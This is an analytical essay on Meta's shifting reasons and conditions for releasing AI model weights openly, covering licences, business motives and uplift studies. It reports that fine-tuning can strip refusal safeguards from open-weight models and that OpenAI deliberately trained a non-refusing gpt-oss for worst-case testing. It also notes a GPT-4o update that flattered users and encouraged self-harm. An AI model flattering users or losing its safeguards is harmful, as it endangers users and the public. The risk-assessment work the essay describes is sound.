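# Meta's Stated Conditions for Open-Sourcing AI, from the 2024 Open-Source Letter to the 2025 Superintelligence Memo

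## Open weights, Llama and the two documents

Meta develops large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. It has let outsiders download many of these models and run them on their own machines, which it calls "open source". On 23 July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (the 2024 letter), where he argued that open AI would be safer than the alternatives. In *Personal Superintelligence* (the 2025 memo), published on 30 July 2025, he wrote that superintelligence, roughly AI that exceeds human ability across most fields, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about what it opened. A third text, *The Future is for Everyone*, followed on 10 August 2026, some months after Meta launched a new model family, Muse.

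Reporters read the memo as a possible reversal. Engadget asked in a headline, *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*, and Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, saw a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases. But Nolan also noted that Zuckerberg had said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in AI's capabilities might make open release unsafe. Meta may have changed its conditions in 2025, or Zuckerberg may have been repeating a reservation he had held all along.

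### What weights are, and why nobody can recall them

Llama is a family of language models that Meta launched in 2023. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word in a sequence. Each prediction requires a very long calculation, governed by numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers process an enormous body of text and gradually adjust the weights to improve the predictions. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released alongside the 2024 letter, has 405 billion weights. According to Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), Meta trained the model on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using more than 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

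The resulting model is a file. Meta compressed it to one byte per weight so that it would run on a single server, which makes the file about 405 gigabytes, small enough for a portable hard drive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying one costs almost nothing.

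Anyone who has the model's weights can run it without Meta's permission and without sending Meta any data. They can also study its internals, as independent safety researchers did with R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that nearly matched the best models of its time. And they can train it further on their own data, which developers call fine-tuning, to adapt it to a task such as legal drafting or to a language that large companies neglect.

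Fine-tuning can also remove a model's protections. A developer normally trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and adds filters that screen its inputs and outputs. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who runs the model independently can trivially disable the filters. The refusal behavior is part of the weights, so it remains when someone downloads them, but further training can erase it, and even well-meant fine-tuning sometimes weakens it. Users have already produced thousands of versions of open text models specifically to disable the safeguards. Altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

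Some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training text. Filtering has markedly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, but one attempt on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model of August 2025, had no useful effect. Casper and colleagues conclude that someone with enough data and patience can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make this laborious.

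The same researchers use two OpenAI models to show why releasing a model's weights is final. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which people could use only through OpenAI's own services. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with the larger gpt-oss model, which people download more than three million times a month. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model's page down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person will find a copy elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, monitor how people use the model, or close the account of someone who abuses it.

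A company that releases a model openly therefore decides only once, based on a forecast, so it must apply any conditions for openness before the release.

Closed models are not the safe choice by default. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), some models might enable acute misuse if opened, others might concentrate power or hold back science if kept closed, and others might pose major risks either way. The same document reports that advanced open-weight models lag the best closed ones by only several months. Withholding a model may therefore delay the spread of a capability more than prevent it.

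### Closed, open-weight and open source

Well before Meta took up the phrase, "open source" had a settled meaning among software developers, who used it for programs that anyone may use, change and pass on for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the formal definition, has since extended it to AI. Its draft of *The Open Source AI Definition* listed the freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system. Weights alone do not secure these freedoms, and *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* also requires the code used to prepare the training data and train the model, along with any training data the maker can legally share.

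| Type of model | What outsiders get | What they can do with it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Access through the maker's products or paid interface | Send requests; in some cases, fine-tune the model on the maker's computers | Claude 4, GPT-5 |
| Open-weight | The weights, usually under a licence | Run, study and alter the model on their own machines | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Open source in the strict sense | Weights, code and shareable data, on terms that allow any use | All of the above, and build a substantially equivalent model | OLMo, Pythia |

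Llama belongs in the middle row, and the Open Source Initiative has objected to Meta's label since Llama 2. *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, its first complaint, pointed out that the formal definition of open source forbids discrimination against persons or fields of work, while Meta restricted commercial use for some users and banned certain purposes. The organisation objected to Meta calling the licence open source, but did not dispute its wish to keep competitors from using Llama. It argues against limits on purpose because nobody can foresee what a technology will be good for. The Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system, ended up in medical devices, aeroplanes and rockets.

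The dispute continued over the Llama 3 licences. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the organisation complained that Meta had added restrictions and accused the company of "open washing". The Free Software Foundation, an older campaign group with its own definition of software freedom, reached a similar verdict on the Llama 3.1 licence in January 2025 and, as Slashdot reported, told people not to use software under it. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, took a milder view. On the day of the 2024 letter, it called Llama's open-source status "debatable at best" but granted that the model was more open than many alternatives.

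Whether a model is called "open source" matters fairly little for safety, because someone who wants to misuse it will ignore its licence, and the weights are just as dangerous whatever the maker calls them. The label matters more for Zuckerberg's claims about freedom and the spread of power, because a company that writes the licence keeps some say over who may build on the model. In what follows, "open source" has Meta's meaning only in quotations from Meta; otherwise the term is "open-weight".

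### Llama from 2023 to 2024

Meta announced the first LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights. It offered the model under a noncommercial research licence and said it would judge applications for access case by case. These limits were meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse", according to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023). On 3 March somebody posted the model on the forum 4chan, and copies spread through AI communities, as the trade publication Computing reported in *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. By July Meta had counted more than 100,000 requests for access. On 18 July 2023 it released Llama 2, free for research and commercial use. Meta (2023) argued that openness was safer because many developers could test the models and fix their faults. It also called an open approach right for "today's AI models", which did not commit it to releasing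 later models openly.

Llama 3 followed in April 2024, and Llama 3.1 on 23 July, in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. Meta presented the largest as the first open model at the frontier, and outside measurement supports this. *Llama 3.1-405B*, a page from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single score, gives the model 128 points, level with OpenAI's GPT-4o and two behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That made it second among the 67 models Epoch AI tracked at the time, but by mid-2026 it ranked 169th of 248. Any promise about "frontier" models therefore covers different systems from one year to the next. Although the weights were open, Meta acknowledged that the average developer would struggle to run the 405B model and pointed to cloud companies that would run it for a fee.

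### The letter and the memo

Zuckerberg published the 2024 letter on the same day as Llama 3.1, to support the release. It runs to more than 2,000 words, and Meta's announcement divides its argument into why openness is good for developers, Meta and the world. Zuckerberg addressed developers first because he wanted them to build on Llama. He told them they could adapt the models freely and need not depend on a closed supplier. Years of frustration with Apple's rules for iPhone apps gave Meta a commercial motive, he wrote. The last part, on power and safety, was also aimed at governments, which he predicted would come to believe that supporting openness was in their interest.

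The timing suited that second audience. *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (Pigman, 2024) described lobbyists in Washington arguing over whether countries like China could turn models such as Llama into weapons. It also reported sceptics' view that Meta had come late to AI and hoped to disrupt its rivals by giving away a strong model. On 30 July 2024, a week after the letter, the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications recommended that the government monitor open-weight models without mandating restrictions on them (NTIA, 2024).

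Unlike the 2024 letter, the 2025 memo accompanied no model. It is about 620 words long. Zuckerberg published it "mere hours" before Meta's quarterly earnings call, according to Windows Central's *Zuckerberg's latest AI pitch isn't about replacing you*, so investors and analysts had access to it when he spoke. Llama 4 had been poorly received in April, and Meta was now spending billions on a new superintelligence lab and poaching researchers from its competitors, according to *Personal Superintelligence*, a newsletter item that shares the memo's title.

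In the memo, Zuckerberg gave that lab a purpose. He wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that everyone should have a personal version that knows them well and helps them pursue their own goals, probably through devices such as glasses. He contrasted this with a view he attributed to others in the industry, that superintelligence should be directed centrally towards automating all valuable work, with humanity then living on a dole. The memo devotes four sentences to openness (61 words, about a tenth of the text) and does not mention Llama.

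This difference in scale limits what a comparison can prove. Zuckerberg wrote the 2024 letter to defend openness and had room for every argument he could find, while the 2025 memo was about something else. The absence of one of the letter's arguments from the memo is therefore weak evidence that he had given it up. A new statement in the memo counts for more, because he chose to include it in a 61-word passage.

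### Reasons, conditions and reservations

Suppose a baker gives her recipes away. "Customers send me improvements" is her reason for doing so. "I'll carry on as long as the café pays the rent" is a condition, which has to stay true for her to continue and which anyone who can see the café's accounts can check. "I don't promise to publish every recipe" is a reservation, which leaves her free to hold one back even if nothing else has changed.

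These statements give her readers different things to rely on. She may well continue for another reason if the improvements stop coming, but her readers have had fair warning if the café starts losing money. They can't tell from the reservation when she will use it, and the vaguer it is, the harder it is to accuse her later of breaking her word.

In practice people mix the three. If the baker said she gives recipes away because she earns nothing from bread, her reason would contain an unstated condition, since it would no longer hold once she started selling bread. Zuckerberg gave the same kind of reason in 2024 when he wrote, in a passage that Nolan quotes, that "releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue". That explains why Meta could afford to be open, but it holds only as long as Meta does not depend on selling access to its models. His line in the 2025 memo about being careful over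 what to open is a reservation. It is based on a concern about safety, but it includes no test that an outsider could use to work out which models Meta will release.

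## The business reasons for openness and what they assumed

In the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg gave five reasons why Meta would benefit from letting competitors download an expensive model for free. Meta needed to avoid depending on a competitor's closed platform, as it had depended on Apple's. Llama would stay good only if outsiders built tools around it. Competition between developers was so close that releasing any one model would give away little advantage. Meta did not rely on selling access to models for revenue. Openness had also benefited Meta before, through the Open Compute Project, where it shares its data-centre designs, and PyTorch, its toolkit for building AI models.

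Most of these are claims about Meta's position in July 2024, and they could stop being true. Tracking whether they still held would have been a reasonable way to judge how long the openness would last.

### Apple, Unix and the need for outsiders

The technology writer M.G. Siegler considered the first reason the letter's main point. Zuckerberg had spent years building apps for the iPhone, where Apple takes a share of sales, sets the rules and can block features. If AI became the next platform and a rival such as OpenAI or Google controlled it, Meta might find itself in the same position.

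This worry is weaker now because Meta can, to some extent, get excellent AI from companies with no power to exploit it. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the French company Mistral had released Large 4, an open-weight model with a trillion weights, by October 2026. Meta could run a model like that on its own servers, and no supplier could take it away. Some of the worry remains because Meta would still depend on other companies to keep publishing good models.

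The argument also has a gap, because a company that fears dependence needs a good model of its own but does not need to share it. Muse Spark, which Meta launched as a closed model in April 2026, protects Meta from depending on OpenAI and Google about as well as an open model would.

Zuckerberg's second reason for openness was that if only Meta used Llama, nobody else would write tools for it, make it cheaper to run or adapt chips to it. He argued that Llama would then fare no better than the closed versions of Unix, an older operating system, which lost out to Linux.

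Meta's record since then counts somewhat against this. Outsiders worked on Llama for three years, but *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (Ars Technica, 2026) says the family still got a middling reaction from users and in independent rankings. Muse Spark was closed and made a clean break from Llama. The next version, Muse Spark 1.1, was also closed, and in July 2026 it tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on a widely used index of model quality, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War* (The Batch). So a large ecosystem did not keep Llama competitive, and Muse did well for a while without one. But Zuckerberg was writing about the long run, so a few months of results from Muse can't refute him. PyTorch, which outsiders help to maintain, is also as useful for building closed models as open ones.

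When Meta opened a large Muse model, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October 2026, it could show what an ecosystem provides. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven programs that can run the model, on chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia. Outsiders were soon adapting the model too. The company Unsloth, for example, published *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, a repackaged version for people who want to run it on their own machines.

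Meta did much of the work itself, though. Its engineers wrote some of the model's most heavily used routines in Helion, a language for programming AI chips. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) reports that these ran between 1.03 and 3.95 times as fast on an Nvidia chip as routines in languages made for that hardware. The same code worked on AMD's chips, where it raised the model's overall output by 3%. Software that moves easily between different companies' chips also reduces Meta's dependence on any single chipmaker, a problem similar to its dependence on Apple.

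The original Apple problem also remains. An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks for its user, needs deep access to the user's messages, files and calendar, which are mostly on phones and computers that other companies make. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) interprets Meta's return to open weights in August 2026 as a way to reach hardware the company does not control. That reading fits the models, since anyone who owns the necessary machines can install them without Apple's approval. Muse Glimmer, which Meta released that month, runs on a Mac or a PC with a single consumer graphics card. Muse Spark Open needs two of Apple's Mac Studio desktops with 512 gigabytes of memory each.

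### Servers and toolkits as precedents

Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its server and data-centre designs, because suppliers standardised on them. Meta also got to use other people's improvements to PyTorch. These benefits were real whatever Meta does later, but they may be a poor guide to what happens when a company gives away a model.

Meta can't reuse outside improvements to a model as easily as improvements to software. A programmer who fixes a fault in PyTorch can send Meta the corrected code, and Meta can add it to the next version. If a hospital fine-tunes Llama on its own records, Meta has no comparable way to add the hospital's changes to the next Llama. Meta can read about the technique if the hospital publishes it, and can see which uses become popular, but this is less useful than finished code.

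Meta uses servers and programming tools but does not sell them. A company gains when the things it has to buy or build become cheap and standard, and loses when its own product does. These precedents applied to Llama as long as Meta used its language model as a component of Facebook and Instagram.

Meta still open-sources its work where its earlier business reasons for doing so apply. In April 2026, Helion moved to the PyTorch Foundation, which looks after shared tools like it. Meta launched Muse Spark with closed weights the same month.

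### How much a release gives away

Zuckerberg expected AI development to remain very competitive, so anyone who downloaded Llama would gain no great advantage over using the next best model. This conclusion would be wrong if one developer pulled far ahead, or if small leads turned out to be worth a lot.

He himself later argued that small leads are valuable. In Meta's 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he called AI probably the most competitive industry in history, where companies copy and absorb one another's innovations within months. But he judged that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable" because people always want the most advanced model, or the most advanced at a given price. He was arguing against government rules that would delay American releases and did not apply the point to open weights, but it applies to them too.

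In both texts Zuckerberg started from the premise that competition was close. In 2024 he concluded that Meta had little to lose by giving a model away, and in 2026 that a slight lead was very valuable. Both can be true of the same lead, because a small lead can be worth a lot. Suppose one model scores a couple of points higher than another on a test, and every customer picks the better one. If its maker then publishes the weights, other companies can sell the same model that day instead of taking two months to catch up.

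Meta would suffer that loss only if it had a lead. When Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024, it scored slightly below Anthropic's best model, so Meta had no lead. This reason for openness weakens as Meta's models improve. In July 2025 Zuckerberg was already wondering whether some releases would mainly help competitors.

This is close to what the doubters in Pigman's article suspected in 2024, when they attributed Meta's openness to its late start. If they were right, Meta should have closed its models once it caught up. Its actions fit that prediction only in part. Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026 even though, according to The Batch's *Life After Llama*, the model fell short in coding and agentic tasks. Its decisions in October fit better, since it released the weights of the less advanced Muse Spark Open but not those of Muse Wonder, a new model it presents as frontier.

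The timing of that release also limited what Meta gave away. Muse Spark Open is a version of Muse Spark 1.2. *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), records that Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 on 5 August. Meta released the weights 71 days later, when it already had Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder. Extra safety training for the open version may explain the delay, but Meta still had the model to itself for slightly longer than the two months that Zuckerberg considered so valuable.

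The 2024 view has some merit, because keeping weights private protects a lead less than one might think. Competitors can train their own models on a closed model's answers, a method called distillation. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) describes how Meta used a form of it internally to make Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark. In the 2026 essay, Zuckerberg defended the practice on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". If others can copy a closed model within months anyway, Meta gives up little more than those months by releasing it openly, though by Zuckerberg's own estimate the months are what matter.

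### Meta begins to charge

Meta's revenue reason is the easiest to check. OpenAI and Anthropic charge for access to their models, so publishing the weights of their best models would undercut their sales. Meta made its money from advertising and could give Llama away without losing customers. That changed in the summer of 2026, when Meta also began selling access to its models.

Muse Spark was closed from its launch on 8 April, although Zuckerberg said that day that the Muse family would include new open-source models. On 9 July Meta opened the Meta Model API to the public, letting developers' programs send requests to a model on Meta's computers and get answers back. At first Meta admitted only developers in the United States, from a waiting list. According to Quartz (2026), Meta had never charged businesses for access to one of its models before. Muse Spark 1.1 cost $1.25 per million tokens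 sent to the model and $4.25 per million tokens it produced.

Zuckerberg described the price as roughly a quarter of what Anthropic and OpenAI charged for comparable models. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, called the pricing "very aggressive and attractive". Both men were speaking as vendors who meant to take customers from competitors. *Meta Sparks A Price War* noted that Meta had been the open alternative to OpenAI with Llama but was now a low-cost competitor with closed models.

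With Muse Spark 1.2, Meta added a second price, the contributor tier. According to Meta's documentation, developers on this tier get a heavy discount if they let the company train future models on their requests and the model's answers. At the version 1.3 prices listed in *Day 0 support*, by the software company LiteLLM, a developer who sends a million tokens and gets a million back pays $5.50 at the standard rate and 30 cents as a contributor. Contributors can make far fewer requests per minute, however. The investor Tomasz Tunguz compared the arrangement to advertising, since users get a lower price in exchange for their data.

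The comparison suggests a drawback of openness that Zuckerberg did not have to consider in 2024. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine sends Meta neither money nor data. Now that Meta gives discounts in exchange for training data, it may lose some money and data each time a user leaves its service for a downloaded copy.

Meta plans to charge ordinary users as well. In the 2026 essay, Zuckerberg promised free versions for billions of people and a "dynamic auction mechanism" to set the price for those who want more computing power. He defended open source as a way to empower people and prevent centralization, reasons that apply whether or not Meta sells anything. He did not repeat the argument that openness costs Meta no revenue.

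Zuckerberg's fourth reason, in 2024, was that selling access was not Meta's business model. That may still be roughly true, since Meta's paid service, which launched in July 2026 at a quarter of its competitors' prices, is unlikely to rival its advertising income soon. But his argument also assumed that Meta had no such sales for an open release to undercut, and now it has some.

### When a reason lapses

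Meta's revenue and competition reasons for openness each depended on an unstated condition. The competition reason holds only while Meta has no lead worth protecting. Meta could therefore close its models without breaking a promise, because it had only described its circumstances, which had since changed.

Meta does not have to close its models when a reason for openness lapses, though, and the order of events in 2026 shows that no single reason was decisive. Meta closed its new model in April but did not start charging developers until July, so charging cannot simply have caused the closure, although Meta may well have had it in mind. Then, on 10 August, Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, according to Fortune (2026). Meta had already been selling that model for five days, so its openness cannot have depended on having nothing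 to sell.

A defender of the letter could argue, largely correctly, that avoiding lock-in and building an ecosystem were always its main reasons for openness, and that they still hold. Meta still has to reach people on other companies' devices, and it still wants chips and tools that suit its models. Zuckerberg has added a national version of the argument, that the United States should lead the open-source ecosystem. Kitson reported that Wang expects open-source AI to dominate the sector and would like developers in China to build on Muse Spark Open.

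These surviving reasons, lock-in and the ecosystem, support less openness than Zuckerberg offered in 2024. In the letter, he wanted Llama to be competitive and open generation after generation. But an ecosystem needs a model good enough that outsiders will use it, which need not be Meta's best. Wang has said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. The surviving reasons can justify Meta's current arrangement, in which Muse Spark is open and Muse Wonder is closed.

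### The conditions Meta puts on users

Meta can also publish a model and protect its sales with a licence that limits who may profit from the weights. Its licence terms have varied a good deal since 2024.

| Model | Released | Weights | Licence | Main commercial limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Up to 405 billion | Llama 3.1 Community License | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission |
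| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | 30 billion | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | 816 billion | Muse Model License | Commercial terms under which "many developers" pay nothing |

The Llama 3.1 limit applied only to companies with more than 700 million users in the month before the model came out, which meant companies on the scale of Google or Apple. A start-up that grew past 700 million later could carry on as before. Companies over the limit had to ask Meta for a licence, which it could refuse for any reason. In practice, Meta seems to have used the clause more to bargain than to exclude. It names Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure among the partners that host Llama, presumably under separate agreements.

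Smaller users had obligations too. Meta's acceptable-use policy prohibited uses such as weapons development, fraud, military applications and the unlicensed practice of medicine or law. Developers had to display the words "Built with Llama" and put "Llama" at the start of the name of any model they built from it and distributed. These branding requirements were easy to meet and advertised the ecosystem that Zuckerberg wanted. With Llama 3.1, Meta dropped the Llama 3 licence's ban on using the model's output to improve other language models.

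With Llama 4, in April 2025, Meta also restricted use by location. According to the copy of its terms at ScanCode LicenseDB, Meta withheld the rights to any multimodal model, one that handles images as well as text, from people domiciled in the European Union and companies based there. They could still use products that others had built with it. The restriction excluded a large group of developers from Meta's newest open-weight models three months before the 2025 memo.

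Muse Glimmer, by contrast, was released under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that long predates language models. Users must keep the legal notices and mark the files they change, but may otherwise do what they like with the model, at any scale and for any purpose. This removes the restrictions that the Open Source Initiative objected to in Llama's licence, although weights and documentation alone do not meet the organisation's full definition of open source AI. Meta could easily offer Glimmer on generous terms because it is about a twenty-seventh the size of Muse Spark Open and Meta was selling access to a much stronger model.

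Kitson suggests that the EU's AI Act may be a further motive for open releases, because it exempts truly open-source models from some documentation duties. The exemption could help with a small model like Glimmer, but it is a weaker motive for releasing a large one, since a model that poses systemic risks loses the exemption whatever its licence.

Meta wrote a new licence for Muse Spark Open, the model that competes with its own paid service. It described the terms in its announcement as "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free". This implies that some developers would have to pay, but Meta did not explain there which ones or how much. Under that wording, Meta could charge companies that host the model and sell access to it, which are also the companies that could take its API customers.

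Early prices are consistent with that. *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026), from the comparison site ModelIndex.ai, listed five outside hosts on 16 October, the day after the release. All five charged the same as Meta, $1.25 per million tokens in and $4.25 out. Companies that host the same open-weight model usually try to undercut one another. These five may owe Meta a fee that leaves them little room to cut prices, or they may have copied its price list on the first day. If the prices stay level for months, a fee or an agreement becomes the more likely explanation, and Meta will have found a way to open a model without giving up much of the revenue.

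## Measuring danger against what a search engine already offers

In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg gave one explicit test of whether a model is safe to release. He argued that the starting point should be whether the model can facilitate more harm than information anyone can quickly find through Google or another search engine, because language models learn from information already on the internet.

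This is a form of marginal-risk reasoning, which counts only the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do. A developer picks a baseline, such as a person with a search engine, compares what people can do with and without the model, and decides whether the difference, known as uplift, is small enough to accept. Zuckerberg supplied a baseline and a comparison but did not say how much extra harm would be too much, so an outsider who measured a model's uplift exactly still would not know whether Meta would release it.

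### How the baseline changes the answer

Repairing a mechanical watch is a harmless skill that can stand in for a dangerous one. In this invented example, 8 out of 100 beginners manage the repair with a library book, 20 with a search engine, 32 with an open-weight model that another company has already released, and 35 with a new model. The new model's developer has a rule against releasing anything that adds more than 10 successful repairs per 100 people.

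| Baseline | Repairs with the baseline | Repairs with the new model | Added by the new model | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library book | 8 | 35 | 27 | No |
| Search engine | 20 | 35 | 15 | No |
| Existing open-weight model | 32 | 35 | 3 | Yes |

The new model is equally helpful in every row, so the developer can reverse its decision just by choosing a different baseline. Zuckerberg's letter used the search engine. In comments for NTIA's July 2024 report, Meta had asked that open models be compared with both older technologies and closed models.

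The basic case for marginal-risk reasoning is that withholding a model that only repeats what is on Wikipedia achieves little and deprives everyone of its benefits. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a six-step method. (One of the paper's 25 authors worked at Meta.) An analyst should first name the threat and the likely attackers, then describe the risk that exists without open models and the existing defences. The analyst should then assess the evidence that open models add to the risk and how easy it is to defend against the added risk, and state the assumptions behind the analysis.

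Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven published studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete, though they stressed that an incomplete study could still be right about the danger. In their own trial assessments, they judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, where defenders can use the same tools. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models let non-experts make such images and the filters on closed models don't apply. So the method does not always favour openness. The researchers acknowledged that it does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

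NTIA adopted the approach to avoid holding open models to stricter rules than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the added risk as an absolute amount, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### The Llama 3.1 studies

Before releasing Llama 3.1 405B, Meta ran two studies, one on hacking and one on chemical and biological weapons. In both, it compared people who had the internet and Llama with people who had only the internet, a baseline close to the one in the letter.

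Sixty-two Meta employees volunteered for the hacking study. Half were experts in offensive security, and half had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each volunteer spent an hour on a practice attack hosted by Hack The Box, a hacking-simulation service, using the internet but no language model. They then spent an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Llama's help. Meta recorded how many phases of the attack each person completed and how fast.

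Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) reported in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* that with Llama, novices completed 22% more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each, while experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain it. No novice finished every phase, with or without Llama, and one experienced volunteer said the AI was "as bad as I am" at the task.

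Wan and colleagues acknowledged that the study could detect only large effects because scores varied so much between volunteers, so a real gain of 22% among novices might well have gone unconfirmed. Everyone used Llama in the second hour, after some practice, which would make Llama look more helpful than it was. But some volunteers ran short of time in that hour, and some were reluctant to interrupt Llama's long answers, which would make it look less helpful.

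For the weapons study, Meta recruited people with relevant scientific or operational experience and put them in teams of two, some with no formal training and others with some training and practical experience. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, reports that each team spent six hours writing a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack, from obtaining materials to delivery. All the teams had the internet, and all but the control teams also had Llama 3 with web search, hundreds of scientific papers and the ability to run code. Specialists scored the plans for qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail and the chance of avoiding detection, using a structured procedure to reduce bias.

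Meta found no significant uplift, either in the pooled results or when it looked separately at the 70B and 405B models and at the two kinds of weapon. It concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of adding to the danger of such attacks. Meta gave the teams search, papers and code, which made the test more demanding than one with a chatbot alone. But *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives neither the number of teams nor their scores, so outsiders can't check Meta's report that a preliminary study had shown the sample to be large enough.

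Meta's announcement, *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), reported that the company had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in either field. The wording is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that Meta had shown there was none.

Meta also tested what Llama could do without a human attacker. A search engine can't serve as a baseline for this because it can't break into a computer. All of Llama 3's attempts to exploit a Windows machine failed. On small puzzles about exploiting software flaws, the 405B model beat OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo by more than a fifth, which Wan and colleagues called incremental progress. In simulated email scams, with another language model playing the victim, it did somewhat worse than GPT-4 Turbo and the Chinese model Qwen 2. Wan and colleagues concluded that Llama was unlikely to pose a greater risk than the alternatives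 already available. Meta was therefore already using its competitors' models as a baseline, alongside the search engine, on the day Zuckerberg published the letter.

### Facts, guidance and practical skill

Zuckerberg's test assumes that a model trained on the internet adds little to what people can already find there. For plain facts, he had a good case in 2024. Kapoor and colleagues noted that language models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but that this information was already public. They cited two studies from early 2024 in which models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack. They also suggested that information might not be the main obstacle to such an attack.

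If they were right about the obstacle, comparing a model with a search engine on information alone misses the more important question of whether the model can help a novice work out what went wrong. A novice in a laboratory may have the right instructions and still fail because they can't tell which step went wrong. A search engine finds documents for them to read, but a model can also suggest a cause from their description of the problem, so it may help more than a search engine even if every fact in its answer is online.

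OpenAI measured this kind of skill before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked biologists with doctorates to write out laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online. The biologists then imagined a mistake in each procedure, described its result, and asked for the cause. On these questions, gpt-oss did significantly better than the open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. It was weaker at spotting mistakes in written procedures, scoring below a strong expert's 54% even after OpenAI trained it further for the task. But on long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, a version that no longer refused to answer beat the experts' score of about 20%.

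So by 2025 an open-weight model could do more than retrieve text. How much a novice would gain from it is less clear. OpenAI gave these questions to models and experts, but a model that answers them well may still be a poor guide for an untrained person, who has to describe the problem correctly and carry out the advice. Meta's weapons study better addressed this because it measured what people achieved with the model. However, its participants only wrote plans, so it could not show whether Llama would have helped them when an experiment failed.

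In 2025, two companies stopped relying on the conclusion that their best closed models added little danger beyond a search engine. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent on 17 July, it treated the model as having "High" capability in biology, meaning that it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before determining whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Both decisions were precautions and don't prove that either model would have helped a real attacker. Still, OpenAI made its decision 13 days before Zuckerberg published his memo about new safety concerns, and Meta's findings on Llama 3.1 would have been a poor guide to models of that strength.

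### Testing the version an attacker would have

A company that keeps a model closed can reasonably test it with its safeguards on, since that is how most people will use it. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to remove those safeguards. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* accused Meta of applying a closed-model test to an open model. The advocacy group could find no sign that Meta had tested whether Llama 3.1 would help with biological weapons after someone had removed its safeguards. Researchers had removed Llama 2's safeguards for $200.

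The criticism was too broad in one respect. Wan and colleagues used versions of Llama 3 without safety training for the simulated email scams, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. But Meta did not mention using such a version in its account of the weapons study. If Llama refused some of the teams' requests, they got less help than a determined attacker would have had, and the study underestimated the uplift.

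OpenAI tried to fix this with gpt-oss by playing the attacker itself. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions that the company investigated before the release:

- Could an attacker retrain the model to reach High capability in biology, chemistry or hacking?
- Would the release significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology?

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one version of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. The first version almost never refused and lost little general ability, so OpenAI's own results support the objection to testing only the released version.

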